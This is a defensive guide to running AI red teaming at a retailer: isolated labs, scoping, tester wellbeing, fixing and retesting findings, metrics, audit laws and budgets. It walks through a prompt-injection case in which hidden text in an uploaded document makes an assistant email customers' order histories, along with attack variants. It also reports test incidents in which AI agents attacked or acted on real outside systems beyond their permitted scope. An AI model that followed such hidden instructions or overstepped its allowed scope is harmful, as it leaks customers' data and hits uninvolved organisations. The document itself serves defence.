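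A person should have a switch that cuts the agent's network connection and ends its process, and someone should try the switch before testing starts. The run should also stop automatically when it reaches a time or spending limit, or when the agent tries to leave the permitted scope. The agent also needs a way to abandon the task. In Anthropic's January incident, the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. Because it could not quit, it looked for another way to finish and attacked a real organisation's machine.

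Someone who did not build the laboratory should confirm from inside it that connections to outside addresses fail. A short script can try to connect to a list of addresses that the retailer owns. The retailer should run the script before every session and after any change to the configuration, and keep the result with the test report. If the test involves a contractor, each company should run its own check, because Anthropic and Irregular had different beliefs about the same connection.

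A configuration check would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests, but not the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Anthropic therefore also asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the laboratory before the real test, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second isolated environment. The retailer does not need to do this for an agent that orders stock, but it should install security updates and keep the laboratory off the office network.

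Isolation makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a model may behave differently in an obviously artificial network. But deliberately giving a model access is also risky. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had given it internet access. The institute told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected. The retailer can avoid most of this problem by saving copies of the web pages its agent needs.

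### Permission to test

The retailer can permit attacks only on what it controls, so its rules of engagement do not cover the model provider, the hosting company, the payment service or the suppliers. Before a large scan, someone should read the provider's terms and ask in writing about anything unclear, including whether the provider permits automated attacks, deliberate attempts to produce forbidden content, and the use of its model as an attacker. The answers should cover the hired testers as well as the retailer's staff. If a supplier has not agreed to take part, the test should use a dummy version of the supplier's system.

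The companies that the AI models entered had not agreed to be targets. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection law, and that neither Irregular nor its customers had publicly said whether they had told regulators. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim files a criminal complaint, and must indict if an offence is plausible. That is not true everywhere, since prosecutors in England and the United States can decide not to bring a case. Many computer misuse offences also depend on what the accused knew or intended, so a misconfigured test may not qualify, though a company would be taking a risk by relying on that defence.

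In a letter about the Meta case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for US federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents. Meanwhile, the retailer should have a written plan to stop the run, preserve the logs, tell the affected organisation and call a lawyer if a test reaches an outsider. The plan should include the lawyer's number because, under UK and EU law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a notifiable personal data breach to the regulator.

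Testers also need an exemption from company rules. *Building an AI Red Team Program* suggests a clause that lets security engineers generate toxic content, despite staff policies against it, for valid testing in the designated laboratory. The handbook's claim that testers will be fired without such a clause is probably an exaggeration, but they shouldn't have to justify racist output to a manager who doesn't know what red teaming is. The clause should name the people, systems and kinds of content it covers, and extend to anyone who reviews the results.

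An internal exemption cannot override criminal law. In many countries, making or possessing sexual images of children is a crime even for research, with few exceptions. The retailer should ban testers from trying to generate such material and tell them whom to call if a model produces it unexpectedly.

### The strain on testers

Zhang and colleagues list several ways red teaming can harm testers. Repeated contact with distressing material can cause secondary trauma, which comes from seeing or reading about what happened to others. Writing one hostile prompt after another is tiring. Organisers may also rely on people from marginalised groups to test for abuse against their own group, which puts more of the burden on them.

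Their article is a commentary, with no sample of red teamers and no measure of how often these harms occur or how severe they are. The argument draws partly on their earlier surveys and interviews with content moderators, who also read disturbing material for long periods. Poor support for moderators led to high staff turnover and class-action lawsuits. The comparison is reasonable for a tester who spends months on self-harm or hate speech, but it is less convincing for someone testing refunds, and most of the retailer's work is of that kind.

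Automation can reduce the strain on testers, but some of it may shift from writing abusive messages to reading them. An AI attacker can produce thousands of these messages in a night, and somebody still has to confirm which ones succeeded. Zhang and colleagues report a similar problem in content moderation, where tools that wrongly flagged harmless posts could add to moderators' work. The flags from one of the retailer's nightly scans already take a long day to read, and they would be much harder to get through if they all concerned hate speech.

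Zhang and colleagues propose training material that becomes more severe in stages, so that new testers do not start with the worst examples. They also suggest showing disturbing images in an artistic or less realistic but still recognisable form, and letting software handle obvious cases while people judge the difficult ones. They offer these measures as ideas for further research, without evidence that the measures reduce distress.

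Rotation, opt-outs and counselling are sensible additions. At the retailer, the most distressing work would probably be testing the recruitment tool for racist treatment of applicants and testing how the customer-service assistant responds to someone who mentions suicide. The head of the team could limit this work to two hours a day and rotate it every week. With only four testers, rotation may not give each of them much rest, so hiring outside specialists for a short campaign may be kinder as well as more effective.

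Testers should be able to refuse a topic without giving a reason or hurting their performance rating. They can do this only if they know what is coming, so job advertisements and exercise plans should describe the material plainly. A tester who belongs to the group under attack may recognise insults that others would miss and may want to do the work, but nobody should assume they want to. That person could help write the scoring criteria while someone else reads the model's hundreds of replies.

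Counselling should be confidential and separate from the tester's management. Zhang and colleagues point out that contractors, online gig workers and volunteers also do red teaming. An employer's counselling service may not cover them, so the retailer should include counselling in outside testers' contracts. Counselling should stay available after the exercise ends, since distress may appear weeks later.

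## From findings to fixes and checkable evidence

One of the seven findings from the retailer's two-week exercise was that hidden text in an uploaded document could make the assistant email a customer's order history to a stranger. The attack worked in 6 of 20 reruns, and the testers rated it critical. Customers are no safer until somebody changes the product, confirms the change works and makes sure the fault can't return unnoticed.

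### From report to repair

The developer who maintains the email tool starts by trying to reproduce the attack from the written record, using the same model version and settings. They should try it about 20 times, because a handful of attempts could easily all fail. If it never works, the two setups probably differ somewhere. The finding should stay open until someone knows where, because the log entry from the exercise already proves that an email left the system.

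Once the attack works, the developer removes everything in the document that the attack doesn't depend on, which makes the cause clearer. The hidden text reaches the model, the model follows it about 30% of the time, and the email tool sends the message to any address it receives. The retailer has full control over only the last of these three weaknesses.

The severity rating should stand even if 30% sounds modest to the developer, because one seller can reach many customers. If ten customers upload the seller's document, the chance that at least one order history leaks is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). An easy repair doesn't justify lowering the rating either, because customers are at risk until it is in place.

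If customers already have the email tool, the retailer should switch it off during the repair and search past logs for messages to addresses that don't belong to the customer concerned. A match could mean a real data breach.

The finding also needs a deadline and one named owner with the authority to change the email tool. *Continuous Red Teaming* sets targets of under seven days for critical findings and under 30 days for high-severity ones. A finding assigned to "the AI team" could wait longer, since those who write the assistant's instructions and those who maintain its tools can each reasonably blame the other. If the owner needs more time, a senior manager outside the product team should accept the risk in writing in the meantime.

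### Filter, retraining or redesign

The owner has three main ways to deal with the fault. The times below are rough guesses for a company of the retailer's size.

| Remedy | What it means here | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Remove white text from uploaded documents | A day | Text hidden in some other way |
| Retraining | Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Weeks, if the provider allows it | Attacks that still get through, and changes in the model's other behaviour |
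| Redesign | Let the email tool send only to the address on the customer's account | A few days | Attacks that change that address or use another tool |

*Continuous Red Teaming* recommends scanners for poisoned documents and redesign for systemic weaknesses, such as an assistant with too much freedom to act. This finding involves both problems. A filter is worth adding on the first day, but it shouldn't be the only fix, because adaptive attackers easily beat most of the published detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

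Retraining makes more sense for a company that owns its model. But even Google's training of Gemini cut the average success rate of Google's own attacks only from about 89% to 42%, and a 42% success rate would be far too high for a tool that handles customers' data.

The redesign is the best choice for the retailer because ordinary software checks the address, regardless of what the hidden text makes the model do. A small drawback is that customers who want to send a transcript to a relative have to forward it themselves.

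*Continuous Red Teaming* also mentions a more thorough redesign, the dual LLM pattern, for systems that don't properly separate user input from their own instructions. One model reads the untrusted document but has no tools, while another operates the tools but never sees the document. The first model should pass on only fixed fields, such as a date and a product number, because a free-text summary could carry the hidden instruction. This takes much more work than restricting one tool, but it may be worth it for the stock-ordering agent, which reads suppliers' websites all day.

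### Retests, regression tests and live detection

Someone other than the developer should run the retest. They replay the original document and then try variants aimed at whatever the repair left open:

- the same instruction in tiny print, in an image or in the file's hidden properties
- the instruction in a product review instead of an upload
- a request to change the customer's registered address before sending the email
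- the order history placed in a web link instead of an email
- an attack spread over two conversations

The address change is especially important to test because attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's assistant to add a new email address. If that variant works, the original finding should stay open. Closing it and opening a new one would make the repair look faster than it was. The tester should also check that customers can still receive transcripts at their own address, because developers will be under pressure to loosen a restriction that breaks a popular feature.

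*Building an AI Red Team Program* says that every successful attack should immediately become a regression test in the build pipeline. This finding needs two tests. The first is a script that asks the email tool to write to an outside address and passes if the tool refuses. As with the permission tests, one run is enough. In the second, the pipeline uploads the document nine times and counts how often the model tries to send the email, even though the tool blocks it. If that number jumps after a model update, the retailer is relying on the tool's restriction alone. The stored documents are working attacks, so only the people who maintain the tests should have access to them.

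The retailer also needs to know when someone tries the attack on the live assistant. *Continuous Red Teaming* describes how to set up an alert for this. The testers run the attack on a pre-release copy, and the defenders confirm that the logs contain the prompts, replies and tool calls. They then check that security staff receive a usable alert, and they write a detection rule based on the attack.

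The chapter's sample rules show why each attack needs its own test. One flags a user who sends more than 50 requests a minute, and another flags repeated refusals followed by slightly altered prompts. Neither would catch hidden text that works on the first upload, but a third rule, which flags unusual sequences of tool calls, might. For this finding, the simplest rule would flag any attempt to email an address that isn't on the customer's account. The retailer should first run that rule on a week of ordinary conversations to see how many harmless requests it flags.

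### Joint sessions of attackers and defenders

In security work, the blue team defends a system. Purple teaming is a joint session in which the red and blue teams work on the same attack at the same time. *Building an AI Red Team Program* describes purple teams as separate groups, but *Continuous Red Teaming* treats purple teaming as an exercise for existing staff, which is more practical for a company of the retailer's size.

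The session has five phases. First, the two sides agree on a narrow goal, such as detecting hidden instructions in uploaded documents. The attackers carry out the attack on a pre-release copy while the defenders watch the logs and alerts. The defenders then work out why the attack succeeded or went unnoticed, and change a filter, an alert threshold or the standing instructions on the spot. The attackers try again. Finally, both sides write down the attack, the defence and what they learned.

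A joint working session can save weeks of passing reports back and forth, but only if someone in the room has the authority to make changes. At the retailer, a three-hour session would need a tester, the developer of the email tool, someone from security monitoring and the fraud specialist. *Continuous Red Teaming* recommends one such session every quarter. The retailer could also hold one after each major exercise, when it has new findings to work on.

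In the chapter's best example, a healthcare assistant leaked patients' names when it read invisible instructions in medical PDFs. The defenders added a document scanner in the second hour, the attack failed in the third, and the scanner went live the next day, compared with a typical 14 days for a fix. The chapter names neither the organisation nor a source, so the example is better read as an illustration than as evidence of how much time a joint session saves.

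The example's method is also weak because the attackers repeat exactly the same attack in the fourth phase, so a filter that recognises only that one document will pass. The retailer should use at least an hour of its session to test variants, and an outside tester who did not help design the repair should test it again later.

Joint sessions are also a poor way to measure how well security staff detect attacks, because the staff know an attack is coming and are watching for it. Only unannounced tests can show whether they would notice one during normal work.

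### Four useful metrics

Together, the two handbook chapters define four measures that a small programme can collect with little effort. Neither chapter gives a source for its targets.

| Metric | Calculation | Handbook target |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Tested system prompts ÷ all system prompts | 100% |
| Time to fix | Average days from report to working fix | Under 7 for critical findings, under 30 for high |
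| Returning failures | Fixed jailbreaks that work again in a new version ÷ all fixed jailbreaks | Under 1% |
| Detection | Simulated attacks that monitoring flags ÷ all simulated attacks | Over 90% |

**Coverage** should count deployed systems and their tools, because readers can learn little about what a product can do from its system prompt (the standing instructions). Suppose the retailer has tested 9 of its 12 AI products, or 75%. If four of the nine have since moved to a new model, it has current results for only five of the 12, or 42%. The figure also depends on a complete list of products. If the marketing department bought a chatbot and didn't report it, the chatbot will be missing from both the tested count and the total.

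**Time to fix** should end only when the retest passes. The separate targets for critical and high findings give product managers a reason to argue about severity, since moving a finding from critical to high gives them 23 more days. An assessor should therefore ask how many findings changed severity level after the testers first rated them.

The target for **returning failures** is hard to use in a small programme. With 30 stored attacks, a single return is 3.3%, so the retailer can meet the 1% target only if none return. The retailer would learn more from a list of the failures that came back and the change that caused each to return.

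A **detection** rate needs the number of false alarms beside it, because a rule that flags every conversation detects every attack. If the assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, the security staff have 50 false alarms to read each day. Small tests also leave the detection rate uncertain. If monitoring flags 18 of 20 simulated attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Which two attacks it missed also matters, since a missed refund fraud is worse than a missed insult.

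*Building an AI Red Team Program* adds a "human bypass rate", which measures how often human testers get past the automated defences. A high rate is a useful warning that the defences create false confidence, but a low rate may only mean that the testers weren't very good.

The chapter also suggests how to report to a company's board, which it assumes cares about risk and not about prompt injection. Its template covers what the company would lose if the AI failed, what percentage of the tested models had a serious weakness, and how much money the team needs. The retailer's version should also list the critical findings still open and who accepted each risk, because a board can do more about those than about a percentage.

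### How the handbook's sample script misleads

*Continuous Red Teaming* includes a short program that uses invented data to calculate the average time to fix and a "bypass rate", which is meant to show how often attacks succeed against each model version. The program shows how a reasonable-looking dashboard can mislead.

The bypass rate is the number of findings divided by the number of attempts. In the sample data, version 1.0 has two findings in 500 attempts, or 0.4%, and version 2.0 has two in 5,000, or 0.04%. Version 2.0 appears ten times safer mainly because an automated tool made more attempts on it. A team could lower its bypass rate every month just by sending more prompts that it knows will fail.

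One finding can also account for several successful attempts. In the retailer's exercise, 31 of 480 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of about 6.5%. Those successes came from seven underlying faults. The script divides findings by attempts, so it would report 7 ÷ 480, or about 1.5%. It labels any version below 5% "HARDENED", so the retailer's assistant would get that label despite having two critical faults, one of which let anyone look up any customer's order and worked in all 20 tries.

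The script also handles missing data badly. It leaves out any version with no findings, so a clean result after 10,000 attempts would never appear on the dashboard. If nobody enters the number of attempts for a version, the script uses the number of findings instead and reports a bypass rate of 100%.

The script's average time to fix leaves out unfixed findings. The four sample findings took 14, 18, 1 and 2 days to fix, an average of 8.75. If the team added a critical finding that had been open for a year, the average would stay at 8.75. A team that had fixed nothing would get an average of zero, the best possible score. The script also averages critical and medium findings together, although the chapter sets different targets for different severities.

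These faults are easy to repair. Suppose the retailer fixed six of its ten findings in 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 days, and the other four have been open for 60 days. The script would report an average of 5 days. Including the open findings at their current age raises the average to 27 days, and it will keep rising until the retailer fixes them. The median is 8 days and will stay there however long the other four take. A useful report would give the median, the share of findings fixed by their deadline and the age of the oldest open finding, separately for each severity.

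The retailer should also report the number of distinct faults separately from the attack success rate and compare success rates only between scans run under the same conditions.

### Evidence from each stage

Outsiders can't observe most red teaming, so they have to judge it by its records. Missing records limit how high a maturity stage a careful assessor will assign.

| Stage | What to keep | How an outsider can check it |
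|---|---|---|
| Informal testing | Session notes with the date, tester, exact inputs, model version and results | Repeat one successful attempt from the notes |
| Scheduled exercise | Signed scope and rules of engagement, the testers' unedited report, untested scenarios, repair decisions and retest results | Compare the signed scope with what the testers attacked |
| Automated scanning | Logs with the versions of the product, scanner, attack set and judge, plus reviewers' decisions and any overrides | Pick a release date and ask for the scan from before it |
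| Dedicated team | Hypotheses, failed attempts, results on new cases, and a second tester's independent replication | Ask the second tester what they had to work from |

The failed attempts in the last row matter because a new attack looks more impressive when nobody knows how many others the team tried first. Replication is less convincing if the attack's inventor sat beside the second tester, because the inventor may have supplied a step missing from the notes.

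A good way to check the whole process is to follow a few findings from beginning to end. For the hidden-text finding, an assessor would ask for the tester's entry, the severity rating, the owner's name, the change to the email tool, the retest with its variants, both regression tests and the alarm. The assessor should choose the findings, because a company will offer the ones it handled best. The assessor can also start from an alarm or a blocked release and ask what happened next.

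The records have to be hard to alter. The retailer can store them where only a few people can edit them, and save a checksum for each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. Keeping the checksums with an outside law firm or auditor would make later edits, such as changes made just before an audit, difficult to hide. It wouldn't prove that the original notes were written honestly.

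Old test records are also a risk, since they contain working attacks and possibly personal data. Using invented customers in tests avoids most of the privacy problem. The retailer should still decide in advance how long to keep each kind of record and who can open it.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

*Continuous Red Teaming* claims that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act both mandate ongoing adversarial testing. Only the EU act is a law, and its explicit requirement for adversarial testing applies to few companies.

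NIST's framework and its generative AI profile, a companion document from July 2024, are both voluntary. The profile suggests actions for managing the risks of generative AI, including red teaming by experts, members of the public or both. It advises organisations to analyse red-teaming results further before basing policy on them. A customer can still make the profile binding in practice by writing it into a contract.

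Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The duty has applied since August 2025. It covers broadly the most capable models, and the act presumes that a model is covered if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains in more detail how to meet the duty, including when to bring in independent evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way.

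A retailer that rents such a model isn't the model's provider, so Article 55 doesn't apply to its customer-service assistant. The retailer needs separate legal advice about its recruitment tool if the tool is used in the EU, because the act classifies many recruitment systems as high-risk and attaches other duties to them.

### The Illinois and California laws

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The comparable laws in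 California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) don't require such audits.

The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the use of outside parties to assess such risks and the defences against them, but red teaming is not named as one of the ten. An auditor could therefore find a developer in compliance without anyone attacking the model during the audit, although red teaming records would be obvious evidence to ask for.

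To protect the auditor's independence, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. These restrictions guard against leaks but make the auditor's conclusions harder for others to check.

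The report must describe the audit's method, any material departures from the rules and the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, and keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. A developer that fails to get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those sums are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so a critical report that customers can read may matter more than the fine.

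One of two laws California passed in September 2026 regulates AI auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering with the state. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. An ordinary red team exercise that the retailer commissions to find faults probably falls outside that definition.

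Registered auditors must keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. Their reports must state anything in scope that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in their evidence or access. They also can't audit their own work, including an assessment they designed or carried out for the client, so a firm that ran the retailer's red team exercise probably couldn't audit whether it was adequate. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their own professional standards.

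The other law concerns independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop and publish the criteria. The text explicitly doesn't require any company to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also describes the framework as voluntary. A company might still want an audit because the law makes one done under a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, when a court considers a claim for harm.

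| Document | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| NIST generative AI profile | Guidance | Nobody, unless a contract includes it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary code | Providers that sign it |
| Illinois act | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with registration from 2029 | Auditors who check compliance with state law |
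| California SB 813 | Law that sets up a voluntary scheme | The state agency and the organisations it designates |

Congress could still override some of the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would bar new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That could remove the Illinois audits. California's registration rules might survive because they bind auditors, not developers. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since called for a version that would leave more protective state laws in place.

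None of these audit laws requires the retailer to have its own assistant audited. Its contracts are more likely to require testing. OWASP gives the example of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which start-ups must conduct red teaming for security, copyright problems, content abuse and other harms. The retailer should read its agreements with the model provider, its insurer and its larger business customers, and list any tests and records they require. When it next hires testers, it can borrow California's rule and require their report to name everything in scope that they didn't test.

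## Judging the stage reached and choosing a target

An assessor should grade each of the retailer's AI systems separately and give credit only for work that the records support. Giving the board a single stage for the whole company would be misleading, because the customer-service assistant undergoes regular scans and exercises, while the marketing department may have bought a chatbot last month without telling anyone.

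### How to assess an organisation

The assessor starts with a list of AI systems. To score 3 on the SANS Institute's inventory question, an organization needs to record an owner, a data classification and an approved use for every system, model and agent. Asking staff isn't enough, because, as Orlando (2026) points out in *Crossing the AI security chasm with the SANS AI security maturity model*, they may not mention tools they aren't sure the company permits. Orlando's employer sells software that finds such tools, but the assessor can find many of them at no extra cost in purchase records, model providers' bills and network logs. According to Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), OWASP expects finding and classifying AI agents to take several quarters, though the retailer could probably list its 12 products in a fortnight.

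For each system, the assessor then records which kinds of testing people actually do and when they last did them. The results for four of the retailer's products might look like this:

| System | What its owner claims | What the records show | What the assessor credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service assistant | Scans before every release and two exercises a year | Logs for every release; one exercise report, with retests | Automated scanning and one exercise |
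| Stock-ordering agent | Continuous testing by the red team | Notes from one afternoon, no retests | Informal testing |
| Recruitment tool | Red teaming by the vendor | A certificate that gives no scope or model version | Nothing until the vendor supplies its report |
| Marketing chatbot | No claim | No entry in the company's list of products | Nothing |

Averaging these four results would hide the most important one, which is that nobody has properly tested the stock-ordering agent, even though it can spend the company's money. The board needs to hear that before it hears about the assistant's good record.

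The assessor should also interview the developers who repair the faults, without their manager in the room. Often only these developers know what happened after the testers reported a fault. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions for planning and reviewing a red team exercise, and several work well in these interviews: who is in charge of the fix, how will anyone check that it works, and what holds the people responsible to account? The assessor should ask about one specific finding, because a developer can describe a general process that nobody follows. If the developer first hears of a critical finding in the interview, the written process isn't working.

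The Cloud Security Alliance has a faster method for assessing a security programme as a whole, and expects a first self-assessment across its twelve categories to take about 30 minutes. The result is enough to start a discussion, but Cycode warns that people often fill in such models from memory just before a board meeting.

### Scoring with the SANS rules

SANS groups its 15 questions into three pillars. Protect covers the security of AI systems, Utilize covers the security team's own use of AI, and Govern covers policy and oversight. A company that can describe what it does but has no document, policy or metric as evidence can score at most 2 on a question. The default profile weights Protect and Govern at 35% each and Utilize at 30%, according to Cochran. The overall stage can be at most one above the Govern score and at most one above the lowest pillar score.

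Suppose the retailer scores 4 for Protect, 3 for Utilize and 2 for Govern. With governance at 2, it can reach Stage 3 at most. In this case the limit changes nothing, because the weighted average is already 3.0 (4 × 0.35 + 3 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.35). If the company had no documents for any of its Protect work, that pillar would drop to 2 and the average to 2.3. Other combinations show when the limits matter:

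| Protect | Utilize | Govern | Weighted average | Highest stage allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.65 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.8 | 2 |

The last row describes a company that protects and governs its AI systems as well as the scale allows, but whose security staff hardly use AI. It can get no further than Stage 2, which is a strange result for anyone who wants to know whether the company's products are safe. The Cloud Security Alliance deliberately leaves the security team's use of AI out of its own model. The governance rule also adds little. The lowest pillar can't score higher than Govern, so the limit based on the lowest pillar already covers the rule, apart from rounding.

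The overall stage depends little on red teaming. Adversarial testing is one of five questions in the Protect pillar, so if the pillar score is a simple average, the question counts for 7% of the total score. Going from no AI-specific testing to the best possible score on that question would raise the weighted average by only 0.35. An assessor who cares about red teaming should report the score for that question separately.

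Documents make a company's grade more trustworthy, which is a good enough reason to ask for them. SANS Institute (2026) goes too far when it claims, in the announcement of its model, that a 30-person company with a documented Stage 2 has a stronger security posture than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without proof. An assessor can't confirm Stage 3 without documents, but the enterprise's systems may still be better defended than the small company's.

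### Choosing a target

The Cloud Security Alliance advises most organisations not to aim for its top level in most categories, because the last step is often large and may remove too little risk to justify its cost. It suggests levels 3 to 4 for many enterprises, with levels 4 to 5 in the few areas that matter most to them, and levels 2 to 3 for organisations that are smaller or new to AI. SANS recommends targets from Stage 2 for a company that barely uses AI to Stage 5 for one that competes on AI security. Cochran thinks most companies that process regulated data or run customer-facing AI should aim for Stage 3 or above.

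None of this advice settles how much red teaming a company needs, since neither model's overall result depends much on it. It makes more sense to look at four properties of each system and match the testing to them:

| Property | Question | What a worrying answer calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | How many strangers can get text to the model, directly or through documents and web pages? | Exercises with outside testers, and an easy way to report failures |
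| Autonomy | What can the system do without a person's approval? | Adaptive attacks on each tool, in an isolated laboratory |
| Data | Whose private information can it reach? | Permission tests on every change |
| Rate of change | How often do its model, instructions or tools change? | Automated scans in the build pipeline |

Exposure is easy to underestimate. IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 74% of enterprise AI environments pull in data from external sources. An assistant that only employees use may still read a supplier's website, which can contain hidden instructions.

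Some companies prefer a single risk score. The *AI Security Governance Guide* (2026), from the software security vendor Mend.io, rates factors such as access and external exposure from 1 to 3 and adds them up, for a total of 5 to 15. Only systems that score 12 or more get a full security assessment. But adding the ratings lets harmless properties offset dangerous ones. A customer-facing agent with write access to critical systems would get the highest rating for both factors, but if it had the lowest for everything else, its total would be 9, or "medium risk". The retailer's refund tool could get a similar score. The guide's advice to rescore a system whenever its access, data or authority changes is still worth following, because giving a system one new tool can make last year's target far too low.

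A company can also reduce the need for testing by giving a system less power. Under what SANS calls the Principle of Least Agency, the company confirms that an agent needs to act by itself before setting its permissions. If a person at the retailer approves every stock order above £1,000, a successful attack can do less damage, and the agent needs fewer red-team exercises. The approvals take staff time, so this works best where large orders are rare.

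A target should be specific enough that the organisation can tell whether it has met it. The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts "improve AI monitoring" with reaching a named level in security monitoring within 12 months. For red teaming, a list of tasks is better than a level. The retailer could decide that by the end of March, every change to the stock-ordering agent will trigger permission tests and an outside tester will have spent ten days testing the agent. The alliance considers an annual reassessment reasonable, with quarterly checks on the most urgent gaps at larger or riskier organisations.

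### Buying or building

Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* (2025) puts the price of outside testing at $25,000 for basic automated testing and up to $200,000 for an assessment of the model, the application around it and the infrastructure beneath. The automated testing is easier to replace, since the best-known scanners are free. But an expert quoted by IANS Research warns that red teaming a company's internal generative AI takes "a lot of custom work", which the company should then turn into automated tests for every deployment.

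Whether to hire permanent testers depends mostly on whether there is enough work for them. Suppose, as rough estimates for the United States, that a specialist costs $220,000 a year, including taxes and equipment, and an outside tester charges $1,500 a day. That money would buy about 147 days of outside testing, the same number that a permanent tester has left for exercises after research and training. A company with less work than that should hire outside testers, unless it also needs the research. At 22 days per exercise, 147 days is between six and seven exercises a year. Two exercises would cost $66,000 with outside testers.

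Cost is only one consideration. ISACA's *Red Teaming for Cybersecurity*, which gives general advice on security red teams, recommends combining internal and outside testers, as the retailer already does. The retailer couldn't outsource all the work, because someone on staff has to choose the goals, take responsibility for the findings and stay after the outside testers have left.

### Three example budgets

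These budgets are estimates for imaginary organisations, not survey data. They use the staff and tester costs above, except that the frontier developer pays $500,000 per person. A full release scan costs $1,600, as it did for the retailer.

| Yearly cost | Small firm | Bank | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own staff | $22,000 (a tenth of one person) | $1,320,000 (6 people) | $20 million (40 people) |
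| Outside testers and bounties | $7,500 | $400,000 | $5 million |
| Scans and other computing | $4,000 | $290,000 | $25 million |
| Laboratory, training and support | Almost nothing | $90,000 | $5 million |
| **Total** | **About $34,000** | **About $2.1 million** | **About $55 million** |

The small firm has 30 employees and rents a hosted model. Its assistant can look up a customer's own account but can't change anything. The main danger is that one customer could see another's data, so the firm runs permission tests first. These tests cost almost nothing to run. The firm doesn't need a dedicated team. A developer spends half a day a week testing changes and reading the results of a monthly scan of 10,000 conversations, and an outside tester comes in for five days a year.

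The bank has 15 AI systems, five of which are agents that can move money or change customers' details. It tests each agent three times a year and each of the other systems once. Those 25 exercises take 550 days of work, which requires four testers. A head of team and an engineer who runs the scans bring the staff to six. The bank also buys two full-stack assessments a year at Forrester's top price. It could hire fewer people if it already has a conventional red team whose members can learn to attack AI systems, but they would need protected time. FS-ISAC's *Know Thyself*, a maturity model for internal red teams from the financial sector's information-sharing body, assumes dedicated operators and does not count penetration testers who do some red teaming on the side.

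The frontier developer trains its own models and sells them to other companies, so one weakness can affect thousands of products. It needs every kind of testing in this report, as well as specialists in fields such as biology, and it needs to give government testers access. Its budget estimate is the least certain of the three because developers don't publish enough about their teams to check it, and the computing cost depends heavily on whether the company trains its own attacking model. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

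The practitioner handbook's cost figures are too poorly sourced to use in a business case for such budgets. *Continuous Red Teaming* claims that a fault costs 100 times more to fix after deployment than during design. It also describes an unnamed bank whose testers found 12 critical prompt injection faults two weeks before a chatbot's launch. The late fixes supposedly cost 80 times what early ones would have, but the chapter gives no source for either ratio. The launch slipped by six weeks, at an estimated cost of $2.4 million in delayed revenue, though delayed revenue isn't necessarily lost. After the bank automated its tests, the next version had only two findings, but the chapter doesn't establish whether the product had improved or the automated tests were missing faults.

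Early testing probably saves money, but the amount varies by fault. Restricting the retailer's email tool takes a few days whether or not the assistant is live. The difference is that order histories may leak in the meantime if it is live.

The prices in *Building an AI Red Team Program* need checking as well. The chapter budgets $500 for a scan of 10,000 prompts at 1,000 tokens each, but at its own price of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, the scan would cost $300. The same scan costs about $120 at the September 2026 prices used for the retailer. The chapter's sample request to a board is for $50,000 of credits to test one support bot before launch, enough for 31 of the retailer's full release scans.

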